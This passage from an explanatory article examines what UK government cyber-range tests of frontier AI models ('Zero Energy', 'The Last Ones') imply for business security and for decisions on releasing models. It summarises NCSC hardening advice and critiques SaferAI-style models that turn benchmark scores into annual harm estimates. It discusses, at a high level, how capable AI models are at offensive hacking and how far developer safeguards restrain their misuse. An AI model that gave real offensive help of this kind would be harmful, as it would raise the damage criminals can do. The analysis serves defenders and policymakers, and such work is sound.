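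These qualifiers had little effect on the ministers' advice. Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic security, and join the NCSC's Early Warning service. Those steps make sense whether task length doubles every four months or every eight. The qualifiers matter more to anyone using the doubling time to predict when a particular defence will fail. The ministers encouraged such predictions when they asked businesses to plan for a rapid increase in capabilities over the next year.

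Officials also described the size of the improvement differently. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that AISI had found Mythos Preview "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any earlier model it had assessed. A week later, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, told operators of essential services that the model was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview's six-step lead in the average on "The Last Ones" could be called incremental, but the first completed attacks are harder to describe that way.

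### The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results in December with a warning about their limits. Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, said they do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or show that a model could get past a good security team, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

He still thought the result was serious enough for every organisation to reconsider its position. Help Net Security reports that he advised treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also told organisations to:

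- remove services from the internet if they don't need to be there, and keep track of who owns the rest
- fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days
- monitor continuously for intrusions, and prepare to isolate and restore systems
- replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor
- protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse their response to an attack

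Much of this advice concerns things that Zero Energy didn't test. The models started with access to the network, so the result can't show how much a company gains by removing services from the internet. The range also had no security team, so the result can't show how much monitoring helps. The advice makes sense because, as Mathur reports, an attacker outside the test would have to deal with the developer's safeguards, gain initial access, and avoid or outpace the defenders. A company can strengthen its network and monitoring, but it can't control a developer's safeguards. Haigh expects those safeguards to matter less, because open-weight models will probably have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

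Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new and said only the urgency had changed. The advice therefore depends less on the score than a release decision does. If AISI's test overstated what the models can do, a company that followed the advice would still be safer from ordinary criminals, who use the same weaknesses. The main loss would be the money and staff time spent moving faster than necessary, which could be considerable for a firm of sixty people that has to install every update within hours.

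### Turning scores into estimates of harm

A company that wants to know how much to spend, or a regulator that wants to know how strict to be, needs an estimate of harm. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have tried to calculate one from test scores. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

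expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each necessary stage. The table shows the calculation with invented numbers for ransomware attacks on small companies.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 |
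| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $31.7 million |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the total more than triples. Small disagreements about each factor multiply in the same way. If one expert thinks AI raises every factor by 20% and another thinks it doubles every factor, the first will estimate that the total roughly doubles and the second that it rises 16-fold.

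Murray and colleagues took their figures for attacks without AI from records of past attacks and had experts check them. To link their figures for attacks with AI to test scores, they described specific tasks from Cybench and from BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws, and asked what an attacker could achieve with a model able to solve them. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used Cybench in a similar way, but only to estimate the chance of creating working malware.

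Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. Each made 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, then revised them after discussion with the others. Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

With the best AI of 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages. In the scenario that human experts also estimated, the simulated experts' figures for the chance of success at each stage were within 6% of the human ones, on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and their estimates of the total increase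 in risk could be less than a tenth of the human experts' estimates.

The most important inputs to these risk models are guesses. No one has measured how many more criminals would attempt ransomware attacks if an AI model could solve a certain puzzle. One of the nine experts gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they argue that publishing numbers lets experts find out where they disagree, which is harder when someone simply calls a risk "severe". This is a good argument for using the risk models to decide what to measure next, but it doesn't make the totals reliable.

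The scores they used have also become much less informative. Cybench is now close to saturation, so two models with very different abilities on a cyber range would get almost the same estimate from it.

Anterola and colleagues applied the same kind of calculation to release decisions, using results from "The Last Ones" instead. They estimated that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through a public service. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer's restrictions would have to cut it to about 1.5% of that estimate (1 ÷ 67.9).

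The estimate starts from annual cybercrime damage of $500 billion (90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion), and its results scale with that figure.

| Annual cybercrime damage | Added harm with public access | Share that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |

Anterola and colleagues chose the other inputs themselves and call them illustrative. They also assumed that defenders would gain nothing from the same AI models. About 73% of the added harm they estimate comes from phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware, which "The Last Ones" doesn't test.

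They are confident only that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. That conclusion could hold despite large errors, since AI would have to add only 0.2% to $500 billion of damage. But they took the $1 billion threshold from SB-53, which applies it to a single incident, and compared it with a worldwide total for a year. Any tool that many criminals found slightly useful might exceed such a low threshold, so it is a poor way to identify the models that need the strictest limits.
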